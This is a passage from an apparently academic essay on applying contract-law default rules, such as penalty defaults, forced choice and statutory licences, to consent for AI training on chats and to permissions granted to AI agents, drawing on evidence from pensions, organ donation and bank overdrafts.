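A legislature could adopt a penalty default for chatbots even if no court had ever applied one to a contract, so whether courts already use them matters less for AI than it did for this debate. Posner also doubted that lawmakers could choose a good penalty default, and that doubt applies to AI too. In *Valuing Modern Contract Scholarship*, an earlier reply to Posner, Ayres argued that lawmakers don't need a complete model because they can often tell which problem is most serious in a particular setting.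 He treated the disagreement as largely empirical.

### A penalty default for people who may not read

Insurance provides some evidence on this, because courts have used something like a penalty default against insurers that write standard terms for consumers. Under the doctrine of *contra proferentem*, a court reads an ambiguous clause against the party that drafted it, which in insurance nearly always means the insurer pays.

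Boardman describes a Texas case about a policy that excluded damage from "water below the surface of the ground". The water had come from an underground main. The insurer argued that the exclusion applied to all water below the surface. The court found the clause ambiguous, because the wording left open whether water from artificial sources was included, and held that an insurer who meant all water "would have said so".

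Boardman argues that this is a real penalty default. The court picks the reading that the insurer dislikes, so that the insurer will write a clearer clause next time, rather than trying to work out what the insurer and the customer would have agreed. An insurer can't contract out of the doctrine, but it can avoid any particular result by drafting more clearly.

Even so, Boardman thinks the penalty does more harm than good. Many customers never read their policy, and some of its clauses would be unclear to an ordinary buyer however they were written. Insurers have little reason to try to inform customers, because their competitors face the same penalty, often with the same wording, and they can recover the cost through premiums. When they do, customers pay for the penalty without learning anything from it. Boardman acknowledges that people are more likely to read the policy after a loss, when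 they can use it to decide whether to press a claim.

Chatbot terms resemble insurance policies in the ways that make penalty defaults plausible. Boardman reports that Ayres thought these defaults most plausible where the better-informed party deals with many customers and its extra knowledge is about the law or the contract's terms. Boardman replies that insurers fit this description if anyone does. AI providers also deal with many customers and know more about the law or the terms than those customers do.

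But AI training differs from insurance in two ways, which point in opposite directions. If the law barred every provider from training on chats without consent, a provider that persuaded its users to agree would have data that its rivals lacked. As long as that data is worth having, the provider would have more reason to ask than an insurer has to redraft. However, a policyholder gets a second chance to read the policy after a flood. A user whose chats go into training usually sees no loss that would prompt her to reread the terms, so if she doesn't learn about training when she signs up, she may never learn about it. A user whose agent deletes a folder does have a reason to reread the terms, but only after the folder is gone.

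### Earlier uses in privacy law

Jerry Kang made a similar argument about privacy in *Information Privacy in Cyberspace Transactions* (1998). He proposed that a company should by default use personal data only as far as the transaction requires. He argued that this default is easier to change than one that allows every use unless the customer objects. There, the customer must find out what the company does with the data and then bargain with a firm that doesn't negotiate with individuals. Under Kang's default, the company already knows what it wants and can simply ask.

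Edward Janger and Paul Schwartz applied penalty defaults to American banks in *The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, Information Privacy, and the Limits of Default Rules* (2002). The Act, passed in 1999, required banks to send customers privacy notices but let the banks share customer data with unaffiliated companies unless the customer opted out. Janger and Schwartz argued that Congress had put the burden on the wrong party. The bank knew what it did with the data, and because it could share the data if the customer did nothing, it had some reason to make the notice dull and none to make it clear.

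Congress required the banks to disclose but gave them no reason to want customers to understand. If the banks had needed consent, they would at least have had to get customers' attention. But they would also have had a reason to make the request sound attractive, and a customer can agree to an attractive request without learning much about where her data will go. The banks' example therefore supports a default that makes the company ask, but it is weaker evidence that the company would then explain where the data will go.

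### What the provider knows

A provider knows which chats it keeps, what it uses them for, who may read them and how well its filter removes names. The user sees none of this, so she is in much the same position as Craswell's buyer. She may believe that her chats stay out of training, and under an opt-out default the provider gains nothing by correcting her. Under a no-training default, the provider has to ask before training on her chats, so either her belief is true or she at least learns from the request that training is possible.

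This disclosure also passes Schwartz and Scott's test because the user can act on it, either by leaving her medical letter out of the chat or by using another service for it.

The corresponding default for an agent is that it has no authority to act until the user grants some. The provider then has to name each power it wants. A user who thought her agent would only draft replies learns otherwise when it asks to send email from her account. Claude Code's Manual mode comes fairly close to this. Where a second model reviews the agent's actions instead, the user may be as safe or safer, but she sees fewer permission requests and so learns less about what the agent is doing.

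The case for a penalty default depends on why the provider hasn't asked. Boardman notes that courts can see what a drafter wrote or left out, but not the reason. Similarly, outsiders can't be sure from a settings menu whether the provider wanted to spare people a question, which would support a majoritarian default, or to avoid a refusal, which would support a penalty default. But a single question at sign-up takes a few seconds, so inconvenience doesn't explain much of a provider's failure to ask it. Inconvenience is a far better reason not to ask about each command when an agent runs hundreds in an afternoon. The penalty default is therefore easier to defend for training, and for the broad powers an agent receives at the start, than for single actions.

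For training, a majoritarian who counts only users may well choose the same default as someone who defends a penalty default. The defender of a penalty default can reach it without trusting a survey, because she only needs to know who has the information and who can easily pass it on. The two views differ on agents, since a majoritarian would let the agent do routine work without asking, while someone who wants the provider to explain itself might still require the agent to ask first.

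How much the provider explains will depend on the altering rule. If any click is enough, a provider can write only "Help improve our models". Schwartz and Scott accept that the law may make a default harder to leave when people don't know about it. Their example is a disclaimer like the kettle seller's, which must be conspicuous as well as correctly worded. A similar rule for training might require the provider to say, next to the button, that its staff may read the chats.

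Schwartz and Scott think that making a penalty default hard to leave contradicts its purpose, since whoever sets such a default wants people to opt out of it. If users who would gladly share their chats don't do so because the form is tedious, the no-training default no longer works as a penalty default and is close to a ban. Someone who wants less training may be content with that, but would need a different argument for it. The opposite failure, in which companies steer people out of a protective default without informing them, is at least as likely.

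A default could make the provider inform a court or regulator instead of the user. Boardman considers a version of the insurance rule aimed at informing courts, which do read contracts. Karkkainen, in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (2006), describes a similar approach in environmental law, where a regulatory default applies only if the company fails to make a satisfactory alternative arrangement. A regulator could likewise forbid training on chats unless the provider showed how it removes personal details. This would avoid relying on users to read the terms, but it would leave the decision to the regulator.

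### What the user knows

So far the provider has had the information to disclose, but the user also knows things the provider doesn't, such as that the folder called "old" contains the only copy of someone's dissertation, or that one message among ten thousand is from her doctor. On these points she is in the position of the miller in *Hadley*. By the same reasoning, the agent should treat her files as ordinary files unless she says otherwise, and the burden of speaking up should be hers.

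The same reasoning can also support an opt-out for training. Suppose ten users in a hundred have chats they would hate to see in a training set, and the rest don't mind. Only the users know which group they are in. An opt-out makes only the ten speak, as the *Hadley* rule does with high-loss shippers. If most users mind, the default should be no training, because those who don't mind are then the smaller group. An advocate of penalty defaults can thus support either default, depending on whose knowledge she starts from and how many users she thinks object.

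Craswell recognised that it may be unclear which party is better informed, and that a lawmaker must then decide whether to settle the question for a whole class of cases or case by case. The difficulty is worse with AI products because each side knows things the other needs to know. One could require the provider to explain what the agent can do and the user to say which of her things need special care.

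This division is sensible, but the user's part depends on the provider's. The miller could tell the carrier about his mill because he understood what carriers do and what a delay would mean. A user who asks an agent to tidy her drive may not realise that tidying can include deleting, so she doesn't think to mention the dissertation.

Suppose that 100 users ask an agent to tidy their drives, and ten of them have a folder that looks like a duplicate but isn't. On a common scale, the burden of losing that folder is 50, of answering a question from the agent 1, and of writing a standing rule to protect the folder 2. If the agent asks everyone before deleting anything, the total burden is 100. If it deletes unless told otherwise, the total is 20 when all ten owners write the rule, but 116 when only eight do, because the other two lose their folders. So the permissive default is better only if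 at least nine of the ten owners already know what the agent is going to do. This calculation favors asking, since it assumes that everyone reads the question and answers correctly.

In this example the provider should speak first. Once it has told users that the agent deletes files, expecting them to name the exceptions is much more reasonable. A single explanation at the start might be enough for an agent that does the same few things every day, but probably not for one that finds new ways of doing a job.

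The user may also have reasons to stay silent that the miller did not. To protect a folder of medical records, she may have to tell the software which folder it is. Schwartz and Scott add that buyers become reluctant to tell a seller with market power what they value, because the seller can use the information to charge them more. Their shipping example avoids this problem by assuming that carriers compete, and they say that penalty defaults in less competitive markets are poorly understood. Only a handful of large providers offer leading AI models, so an argument that relies on users to declare what matters to them is weaker in that market than it was for the miller.

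Sometimes neither side has the information. An agent may treat "clear out the old photos" as permission to empty a backup, and neither the provider nor the user may have foreseen this. No default can make them disclose what they don't know, but a rule about who pays for the damage might still give the provider a reason to find out by testing the agent.

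## The case for forcing a choice, or for taking the choice away

Majoritarian and penalty defaults both give silence a meaning and bind users who never open the settings menu. Some critics think a user's silence should not determine anything important, and would either force every user to choose or impose a mandatory rule.

### Can a default rest on consent?

A provider may say that users accepted its default when they signed up. Stone examines what that could mean. If the parties knew the default and could have changed it with almost no effort, they did accept it, but they hardly needed a default. If they didn't know that a default existed, or what it was, it is hard to see how they agreed to it. The question is harder when a person knows the term and dislikes it but leaves it alone to save trouble. She has agreed to a package of an unwelcome term and less bother, but anyone who holds her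 to the term because the package suits her is relying on her preferences, not just her consent.

Craswell had argued that a court can't use a theory based on consent to choose a default. Randy Barnett disagreed in *The Sound of Silence* (1992). He argued that people who show that they intend to be legally bound also consent to the legal system that will fill the gaps in their contract, and that in some circumstances this justifies whatever defaults the system has. In other circumstances, he argued, consent justifies the default that matches the common-sense understanding in the parties' community, because people who say nothing are probably relying on that understanding. And if only one party knows the legal rules, a conventional default gives that party a reason to explain any unusual term it wants.

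For chatbots, Barnett's argument probably favours a no-training default. DuckDuckGo's survey found that many users don't know that companies train chatbots on conversations, so silence can hardly be understood to mean "yes". But the argument depends on a shared understanding that users may not have. A programmer may assume that the maker of a coding tool studies how people use it, while a man asking a chatbot about a rash may assume the opposite. If users differ that much, silence has no clear conventional meaning, and the obvious response is to ask them.

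Stone thinks such differences don't undermine her defence of majoritarian defaults as a starting point for discussion. Her example is a sales contract that states no price, where American law supplies a reasonable price at the time of delivery. She would be more cautious where one side has market power, since the market price may reflect that side's interests. The same caution applies to a training default copied from what most providers do. Timing is also a problem, because a provider can train on a chat before the user objects.

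### Making everyone answer

The argument from autonomy is that some decisions belong to the person they affect, and that a default can settle them without her noticing. A forced choice makes her aware of the decision and leaves it to her.

Courts sometimes do something similar by refusing to fill a gap in a contract, so the parties have to fill it themselves. In *Varney v Ditmars* (1916), an employer had promised an architect an extra $5 a week and a "fair share" of the profits for finishing three projects. The New York court would not invent a share, though it let the architect claim the value of work already done. Stone defends the result because the court had no neutral way to decide what the two men meant by "fair".

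The main evidence on forced choice comes from retirement saving. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), Carroll, Choi and colleagues studied a large American financial company that had used something close to a forced choice, though not as an experiment. The company offered a 401(k), a retirement account into which employees pay part of their salary. Until November 1997, new full-time employees had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join. For convenience, the company then replaced the form with a free telephone number, and anyone who did nothing stayed out of the plan.

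The study compared 2,231 people hired between January and July 1997 with 2,349 hired in the same months of 1998. After three months, 69% of the form group had joined, against 41% of the telephone group. The gap shrank to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. The telephone group took thirty months to reach the form group's three-month level.

These figures suggest that the form mostly brought forward a decision that people would have made anyway, and the deadline doesn't seem to have made them careless. Employees who joined through the form were no more likely to stop contributing later. They also chose savings rates close to those that similar employees in the telephone group had reached after thirty months, and their choices were slightly less erratic.

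The company moved from paper to telephone at the same time, so Carroll and colleagues could not separate the two effects. Employees in the form group also believed that if they missed the 30-day deadline, they would have to wait until January. That belief alone can't explain the result, because the gap would then have disappeared within a year. Other changes, such as the chance to borrow from the account, made joining more attractive to the telephone group, so the true effect of the form may be larger.

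The bigger difficulty is applying the result to chatbots. The employer added at least 50 cents to every dollar an employee saved, up to 5% of her pay, so many of those who didn't enroll were probably procrastinating. A chatbot user who ignores a setting may be procrastinating too, but she gets no such bonus for agreeing to training. The study is evidence that a deadline makes people decide sooner, but not of what chatbot users would decide.

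### When a forced choice beats a default

Carroll and colleagues also built a model of why people stay with a default they dislike. In the model, people wait partly because changing it may be easier on another day, which is sensible, and partly because they give too much weight to immediate trouble. Suppose filling in a form takes 10 units of trouble, each month's delay adds 4, and a person counts future trouble at half its value. Acting now feels like 10 units, while acting next month feels like 7, half of the total of 14, so she waits. A month later she faces the same comparison and may wait again, even though she meant to act.

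A forced choice removes the option of waiting. In the model, it works best when people procrastinate a lot and the right answer differs widely between them. A default is better when nearly everyone has the same best answer, because it spares them the trouble of choosing, or when people don't know enough to answer well. Carroll and colleagues therefore thought a forced choice was better suited to deciding how much to save, which depends on an employee's own circumstances, than to deciding which funds to buy.

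The questions a chatbot provider might ask differ in the same way. A user can probably say whether she minds if staff read her conversations. She is much less able to judge how likely a trained model is to repeat something from them, and requiring an answer won't inform her. If she guesses, the provider's record of her choice is very little evidence of what she wants.

Forced choices can also add up. Besides training, a provider could ask about staff access, advertising, how long it keeps chats and which outside services may receive them. Someone who uses ten services that each ask these five questions has fifty to answer, and more whenever a company revises its terms. Web hosts could ask every new website owner about training, and an agent that asked before every action could ask more than fifty questions in an afternoon. People who face that many questions will probably stop reading them,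 so a forced choice works best if designers save it for the few questions that matter.

People who refuse to answer can also lose access to something they value. A new customer who dislikes the question can go elsewhere, but someone with two years of conversations in her account may have to answer before she can reach them, and she may click whatever gets her in. Stone makes the related point that when a court refuses to fill a gap in a contract, the parties can lose an agreement that both wanted to keep. In *Oglebay Norton v Armco* (1990), the pricing formula in a very long-term shipping contract had failed after both companies had invested heavily in the relationship. Stone supports the Ohio court's decision to set a price and keep the contract in force.

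### A compulsory screen with the answer filled in

A screen that every user must pass forces a choice only if the user has to select an answer to continue. If "Yes" is already selected, the user can press "Continue" without deciding, and the provider's default applies just as it would in a settings menu. This distinction matters for the choice screen that Anthropic showed its users in 2025.

Suppose 1,000 users reach a screen asking whether the provider may train on their data, and 400 of them click through without reading. Of the 600 who read it, 180 agree and 420 refuse. If "Yes" is already selected, the provider records 580 agreements and can report that most users said yes. If the screen instead shows two equal buttons in random order with neither selected, the careless users split about evenly, and the provider records about 380. That still exceeds the roughly 300 who would agree if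 everyone read the question, but the errors no longer all favour the provider.

The company that Carroll and colleagues studied also fell short of a pure forced choice, because it treated employees who never returned the form as having declined, though it didn't publicise this. Only about 5% failed to return it, probably because it came in a packet with legally required forms and the personnel department sent reminders. A preselected answer matters much more than a hidden default that almost nobody reaches, because accepting it is the easiest way past the screen.

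### Terms that no click can change

A forced choice does nothing for people who never see the question, such as the friend whose letter a user pastes into a chat, and little for users who can't judge the risk. A mandatory rule can protect both groups.

American contract law already puts a duty of good faith into every contract. Stone argues that the parties should not be able to disclaim it, because she thinks free assent alone doesn't make an agreement morally binding. The parties must also be trying, in good faith, to work out what justice between them requires, and their answer must be plausible and not infringe the rights of outsiders. She would sometimes let a court limit even an express term. The case for doing so is stronger when the term is unjust on any plausible view and one party imposed it with little consultation. Many terms of service meet the second condition, since users have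 no part in writing them, but a court would still have to find the term unjust.

A duty of loyalty would go further than good faith. A trustee who manages money for a child must put the child's interests before his own, and a similar duty could apply to AI providers. A provider might then train on chats to improve its answers, but it could not use a woman's account of her debts to sell her an expensive loan. An agent booking a flight could not choose a more expensive ticket to earn the provider a commission from the airline. Users would not have to foresee these abuses or find settings to prevent them.

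The weakness of a duty of loyalty is that it is vague. Stone cites Paul MacMahon's research on good faith, which found that courts often defer to the defendant and sometimes require proof of an improper motive or something close to dishonesty. She thinks courts are right to be somewhat cautious, because the parties have the authority to decide what is fair between them. But a duty of loyalty may do little for a user who has to prove a bad motive inside a large company.

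A ban on a particular use is easier to apply. For example, a law could forbid providers from passing conversations about health to insurers, and a regulator could check whether they complied. But a ban also binds people who want an exception. A woman with a rare disease might gladly let a developer train on her medical history, and a ban on training with health data would prevent that. Mandatory rules are therefore easiest to defend where few people would want an exception, or where one person's permission puts others at risk.

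### Paying authors instead of asking them

For published work, the leading proposal for a mandatory rule is a statutory licence. It would let a developer train on a work in return for a payment, and the owner could not refuse. The author would still be paid, unlike under a free exception for training.

The argument for it is the cost of asking. Suppose each of 100 works is worth 20 to a developer, and 80 of the authors would accept anything above 5. If each negotiation costs 25, no deal takes place. A licence that pays 10 per work would leave those authors 5 better off each and the developer 10 better off per work. The other 20 authors object strongly, and for each of them the use is a loss of 50. The total benefit is then:

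value to the developer − losses to the authors = (100 × 20) − (80 × 5 + 20 × 50) = 600

If the objectors would lose 100 each instead of 50, the licence does 400 more harm than good. The payment doesn't change either total, because it only moves money from the developer to the authors. A higher fee would compensate more authors, but no single fee suits both an author who would have agreed for almost nothing and one who would have refused any offer.

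In December 2025, an Indian government committee recommended letting developers train on copyrighted works without negotiating individual licences, while giving creators a legal right to payment (LiveLaw, *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*). It rejected both a copyright exception without payment and voluntary licensing (European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency, *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing*, 2025). A central body would collect royalties tied to the developer's revenue, some of which would be retrospective according to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*. Developers would owe nothing until they launched a commercial product (Free Press Journal, *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model*).

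The plan has since stalled. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the committee had not prepared its second paper, which the government had promised by February. The Delhi High Court has also disagreed with the first paper. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, reports the court's view that developing language models would become unviable if training needed licences from many sources. This is a strong objection to asking every owner for permission, but less so to a single blanket licence, under which the developer would pay without having to negotiate with each owner.

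Australia's government has moved towards a licence more recently. It ruled out a free exception in October 2025, and in July 2026 the prime minister promised artists control over how their work is used and at what price. By October 2026 the government was planning a law that would let AI companies use authors' work without getting a licence from them, according to the Authors Guild's *Australia May Legalize AI Training on Your Books* (2026). The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents rightsholders, wrote to the prime minister on 2 November that the options included a statutory licence, licensing quotas and extended collective licensing. Extended collective licensing lets a body that represents many authors license non-members' work too, usually unless they object. The government had not yet published a bill. In early December, Bansal's *AI is learning from creators' work* (2026)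 noted that a parliamentary committee had backed paying creators.

Neither country had enacted a licence by then. In the United States, courts had not settled whether training on copyrighted work without permission is lawful, according to Giella (2026) in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*. The British government was still reviewing how much control creators should have, and its August 2026 reply to Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, promised that the review would consider transparency about training data.

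The Digital Creators Coalition objects that authors would receive a tiny fraction of their work's value and that voluntary licensing would cease. The coalition has an obvious interest, but its second objection is plausible. A developer that can use a novel at the statutory price has little reason to offer more, unless the publisher can add something, such as a clean digital archive. Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025) argues for asking first, because copyright gives creators the final say over how others use their work. It cites an estimate that licensing accounts for about $1 billion, or 0.1%, of the major AI companies' expected spending on AI. The companies could probably afford to pay more, but that doesn't show they could negotiate with millions of separate authors.

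A licence that authors could leave would avoid part of the conflict. If all 20 objectors in the example leave, at 2 units of trouble each, the total benefit rises from 600 to 1,160. But that licence is an opt-out default, so its success depends on objectors hearing about it and developers respecting their refusals.

### Choosing not to choose

Defenders of defaults can reply that a forced choice disregards people's possible wish not to be bothered. Sunstein (2014), in *Active Choosing or Default Rules*, points out that people often know when a subject is difficult and unfamiliar to them. They may prefer to leave the decision to someone else, as a patient might when choosing between two drugs. Making them decide anyway is paternalistic, even if the designer means to respect their autonomy.

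Sunstein says in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014) that whether to force a choice depends largely on the burden of making decisions and the harm from getting them wrong. The earlier example of 1,000 chatbot users shows how the two trade off. A wrong setting harms an unwilling user by 5 units and a willing one by 2. As before, one in ten people with the wrong setting changes it. Answering a compulsory question is a burden of 1 unit, the same as changing a setting.

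| Total cost | 700 willing, 300 unwilling | 300 willing, 700 unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | 1,380 | 3,220 |
| Opt-in | 1,330 | 570 |
| Forced choice, everyone answers correctly | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Forced choice, one in five answers wrongly | 1,580 | 1,820 |

With 700 willing users, a forced choice beats both defaults as long as fewer than about 11% answer wrongly. With 700 unwilling users, which is closer to what the surveys suggest, opt-in beats a forced choice even if nobody answers wrongly. This comparison is somewhat unfair to forced choice, because answering a question on the screen is easier than finding a menu. If the effort of answering is set at only 0.3, a forced choice also beats opt-in with 700 unwilling users, provided that fewer than about 7% answer wrongly. The case for forcing a choice therefore depends heavily on how clearly the provider words the question.

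Sunstein prefers active choice to defaults where people understand the subject and their situations differ, and The Regulatory Review's *Active Choosing versus Default Rules* reports that he also gives weight to whether they like choosing and whether they trust whoever sets the default. He also considered personalised defaults, which use what a company knows about a person to guess her answer. When he asked people about "predictive shopping", in which a company uses their past purchases to choose for them, most preferred to choose for themselves. An AI provider could guess a user's privacy preferences from her chats, but it would have to analyse the chats before knowing whether she objected to that.

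A compromise is to let people decline to choose. The screen could offer "Yes", "No" and "Use the standard setting", with none preselected. This respects a user who would rather not decide, and her click, unlike silence, shows that she saw the question. Someone still has to choose the standard setting, though, and a user who doesn't trust the provider has little reason to let it choose.

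## Do people leave defaults in place?

In the example of 1,000 chatbot users, the better default depended on whether more than one in five of the users with the wrong setting changed it. Most of the evidence on how often people change a default comes from pensions and organ donation.

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed its 401(k) retirement plan in April 1998. Earlier recruits had to sign up, while the company enrolled later recruits automatically, at 3% of pay, unless they declined. Among employees with 3 to 15 months of service, 37% of the earlier recruits belonged to the plan, compared with 86% of the later recruits. The company had also begun to let recruits join sooner, but this seems to have made almost no difference.

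These two figures put limits on how many people switch. Suppose that both groups had the same wishes and that only people who disliked the default left it. Then 37 in every 100 would join under either rule, 14 would stay out under either, and the other 49 would keep whichever default the company chose. We can't tell from the figures what those 49 wanted. If they all wanted to save, 37 of the 86 people who wanted to save signed up, or 43%. If none of them did, 14 of the 63 people who wanted to stay out left the automatic plan, or 22%. So even in the most famous case of a sticky default, at least one in five people with the wrong setting changed it within about a year. Chatbot users may well switch less often, because they have nothing like the deduction on an employee's payslip to remind them that their chats are training a model.

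The default mattered most to the people who earned least. Participation in the lowest pay group was 13% under the old rule and 80% under the new one, while in the highest group it was 68% and 95%. The default also affected people who would have joined anyway. Three-quarters of the automatically enrolled members contributed exactly 3%, a rate that only about a tenth of other members chose. Madrian and Shea calculated that people who joined only because enrollment was automatic could not account for the whole difference. About 12% of the new recruits apparently accepted 3% but would otherwise have joined at a different rate.

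The other famous result concerns organ donation. According to *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), teachers often illustrate the power of defaults with a chart from Johnson and Goldstein (2003) that compares 11 European countries. In the seven where people were donors unless they objected, about 98% counted as consenting, against about 15% in the four where people had to sign up. But the 98% are everyone who had not objected, so the chart can't show how many of them had thought about donation or even knew the rule.

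Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment in which 161 people imagined moving to a new state and were asked whether they would be organ donors. With an opt-in, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% with an opt-out and 79% when they had to choose without a default. Changing the answer took one click, so effort can't explain much of the gap. The opt-out result was far closer to what people chose without a default. For AI training, the surveys suggest that an opt-in would come closer.

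Jachimowicz, Johnson and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of an opt-in with an opt-out, covering 73,675 people. Where the choice was yes or no, the opt-out raised the share of people who ended up with the option by 27 percentage points on average. But the effect varied so widely that this average is a poor guide to what a default will do in any particular settings menu. The opt-out clearly increased take-up in 46 of the comparisons, had no clear effect in ten, and reduced take-up in two.

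### How well the findings have held up

Journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect, which can inflate the average of published results. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed about 200 publications on nudges, which are techniques that steer people's choices without forbidding anything. Correcting for publication bias reduced the average effect from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For changes to the structure of a choice, the group that includes defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.43. Maier and colleagues called the evidence on this group undecided, a milder conclusion than their title suggests.

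Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that an average near zero can hide large effects. The correction assumes that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Few published nudges backfire, so under that assumption many others must have backfired and gone unpublished. Those studies may exist, but the same data would also fit if most nudges do little and a few do a lot. Using a different method, Replication Index estimates that about 72% of the statistically significant positive results would be significant again in exact repeats of the studies.

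For defaults in particular, Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that the literature exaggerates the effect. Their test suggested that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, although they warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. Publication bias also can't account for a 49-point gap inside one company, though it might explain why that company became the standard example.

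Another criticism is that automatic enrolment brings more people into pension plans but may not add much to their savings. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes a warning from Madrian and Shea themselves, who found in simulations that it could even reduce total 401(k) savings after a few years, because so many people stay at the low default contribution rate.

*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) has since measured the long-run effect at nine firms by comparing 62,430 employees hired in the year after a firm introduced an automatic policy with 55,937 hired in the year before. Projecting from the first year of service, as the early studies did, implies that the policies raised saving by 2.6% of pay. The full estimate is 0.6%. Employees who had to sign up gradually caught up with the others. Many people also left before they had earned the right to keep their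 employer's contributions, and leavers cashed out 42% of their balances.

This result is less reassuring for AI training than for saving, because the early period, when defaults are strongest, matters more. A saver who joins two years late can make up the difference by contributing more, but a user who finds the training switch after two years can't remove what a model has already learned from her chats.

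### When a default has to pass a second test

The organ donation figures have a similar weakness, because they count people on a register rather than transplants. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) followed Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, which all switched to presumed consent, an opt-out system for donation. Donation was already rising by about 2.7% a year, and it neither jumped nor grew faster after the switch. The best estimate of the switch's effect was a 1.7% decrease, too small to distinguish from zero.

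Other researchers disagree. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020) reviewed earlier work in *Does changing defaults save lives?* and concluded that donation and transplant rates are higher under presumed consent, though many other factors matter. Schulze Spuentrup (2023) compared countries that switched with weighted combinations of countries that didn't, and found that an opt-out considerably reduces the shortage of organs. Dallacker and colleagues object that earlier studies of countries over time did not allow for growth in donations that would have happened anyway. But their study covers only five countries, so an opt-out could still have a modest benefit elsewhere.

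An opt-out may also change what other people do. The University of Nottingham's *Opt-out organ donation policies are reducing the amount of living donors* (2025) describes an analysis of 24 countries from 2000 to 2023. Under opt-out, deceased donors rose by 7%, which could be chance, while living donors fell by 29%, perhaps because people assumed that the law had solved the shortage. The economist Stefan Felder disputes the second figure. According to the University of Basel's *No evidence of crowding out for living organ donations through opt-out regulation*, he found that it depends heavily on which countries are used for comparison, and he attributes the fall to the pandemic.

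A 98% consent rate might not produce many more donors, partly because doctors in many countries still ask the family. Relatives learn something about a dead person's wishes from a signed donor card, but very little from the fact that he never objected. American data cited by Kessler and Roth (2025) fit this explanation. Among medically suitable brain-dead patients in New England, organ recovery was 33 to 44 percentage points more common when the patient had registered. Registered donors may also have more willing families, so registration itself probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

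If the training setting is on, the provider can use a chat without asking anyone else what the user would have wanted, whereas in organ donation the family may be asked. The default therefore affects training data more directly than it affects transplants, even if people are no more likely to leave it in place.

### Why people stay, and whether they have agreed

*When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) draws on a survey of employees who had kept a default in their retirement plan. Respondents could give more than one reason for doing so.

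| Reason for staying | Share of those who stayed | Had they agreed to the default? |
|---|---|---|
| Never got around to choosing | 37.9% | Hardly, since they had put the decision off |
| Lacked information about the options | 28.4% | Not in any informed way |
| Believed the employer endorsed the default | 20% | Yes, if the employer really meant it as advice |
| Did not know they could opt out | 19% | No |
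| Did not expect to stay long enough to benefit from switching | 13.4% | Yes, after weighing it up |

Researchers usually group such reasons under a few causes. The differences between them matter here because they affect who we would expect to leave the default and what we can infer when someone doesn't object.

If effort keeps people with a default, removing a few clicks should lead many of them to switch, starting with those who have the most to lose by staying. On this explanation, someone who stays has accepted the default in Stone's thin sense, as part of a package that involves less bother. But people respond to the effort they expect. Willis gives the example of a computer novice who never changes her browser because she thinks it will be difficult, although the process is quick and almost automatic.

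If people keep a default out of inattention, making it easier to switch does nothing for those who have never heard of the option, while a plain notice might help them a great deal. Their silence isn't evidence that they agree. The Christian Institute's *Ten years on* quotes Jane Noyes, a researcher at Bangor University, as saying that many people in Wales still don't realise the law presumes their consent. The law had been in force there for about a decade, so publicity at the start doesn't guarantee that people will know.

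People may also read a default as advice. If so, they should keep it more often when they trust whoever set it, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study that found this. They also had two trained coders rate how strongly each of their 58 comparisons suggested a recommendation, and defaults that looked like recommendations had larger effects. Following advice can be reasonable, as when a patient takes a prescribed drug. But a provider that wants chats for training is a poor adviser on whether to share them. A user who leaves the switch on because "they must have set it up sensibly" has agreed to rely on the provider's judgment, and may not know that the provider benefits when she does.

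Loss aversion is the hardest case. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and the default can determine which outcome feels like a loss. A user whose chats already train the model may feel that opting out means giving up a role in improving it. If training had been off, she might have felt that turning it on meant giving up privacy. Both times, she would pay attention, understand the question and sincerely prefer the default. Her consent would be real, but a regulator couldn't use it to decide which default to set, because it resulted from the default.

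The studies don't settle how much each cause contributes. Defaults that coders rated as seeming more like the status quo had larger effects, as loss aversion predicts, but the rated effort of changing the default made no difference. Jachimowicz and colleagues urge caution about the result for effort because few experiments vary it much. Governments sometimes vary it a lot. Chile at first let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

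How long people take to decide also seems to matter. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) reports four experiments in which defaults had more influence when people decided quickly and little or none when they took longer. If that holds for software, a default will look more popular when people hurry through a sign-up screen than when they have a few minutes to think about it.

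### Defaults that slip

In pensions, the employer, the plan's manager and most employees all gain when more people save. Willis argues that this shared interest is a large part of why people stay in a pension plan after being enrolled automatically. Her main counterexample is the overdraft.

When an American customer pays by debit card without enough money in the account, the bank can refuse the payment or cover it and charge a fee. Since 2010 a federal rule has barred banks from charging that fee on everyday card payments and cash withdrawals unless the customer has agreed to the service. The default protects the customer, and lawmakers modelled it on automatic enrolment. But the banks wanted the fees, and they ran the process for giving up the protection.

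Willis found that banks could undo every force that normally keeps people at a default. Effort, for example, should have favoured doing nothing, but *When Nudges Fail* (Credit Slips, 2013), her own summary of the research, explains that banks made keeping the default more burdensome than leaving it. A bank can do this by asking repeatedly. Suppose it asks each customer once a month, and each time 5% of those who have so far refused say yes just to stop the requests. Because the bank accepts one yes as final but keeps asking anyone who refuses, 46% have agreed after a year (1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46), even though 95% of those asked refused each time.

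The customers who leave a default may also be the ones it was meant to protect. Banks earn the most fees from customers who overdraw most often, so they have the most reason to persuade those customers to leave. A majoritarian hopes instead that the few who leave a good default are those it doesn't suit. Counting how many people stayed would not show which kind of customer left.
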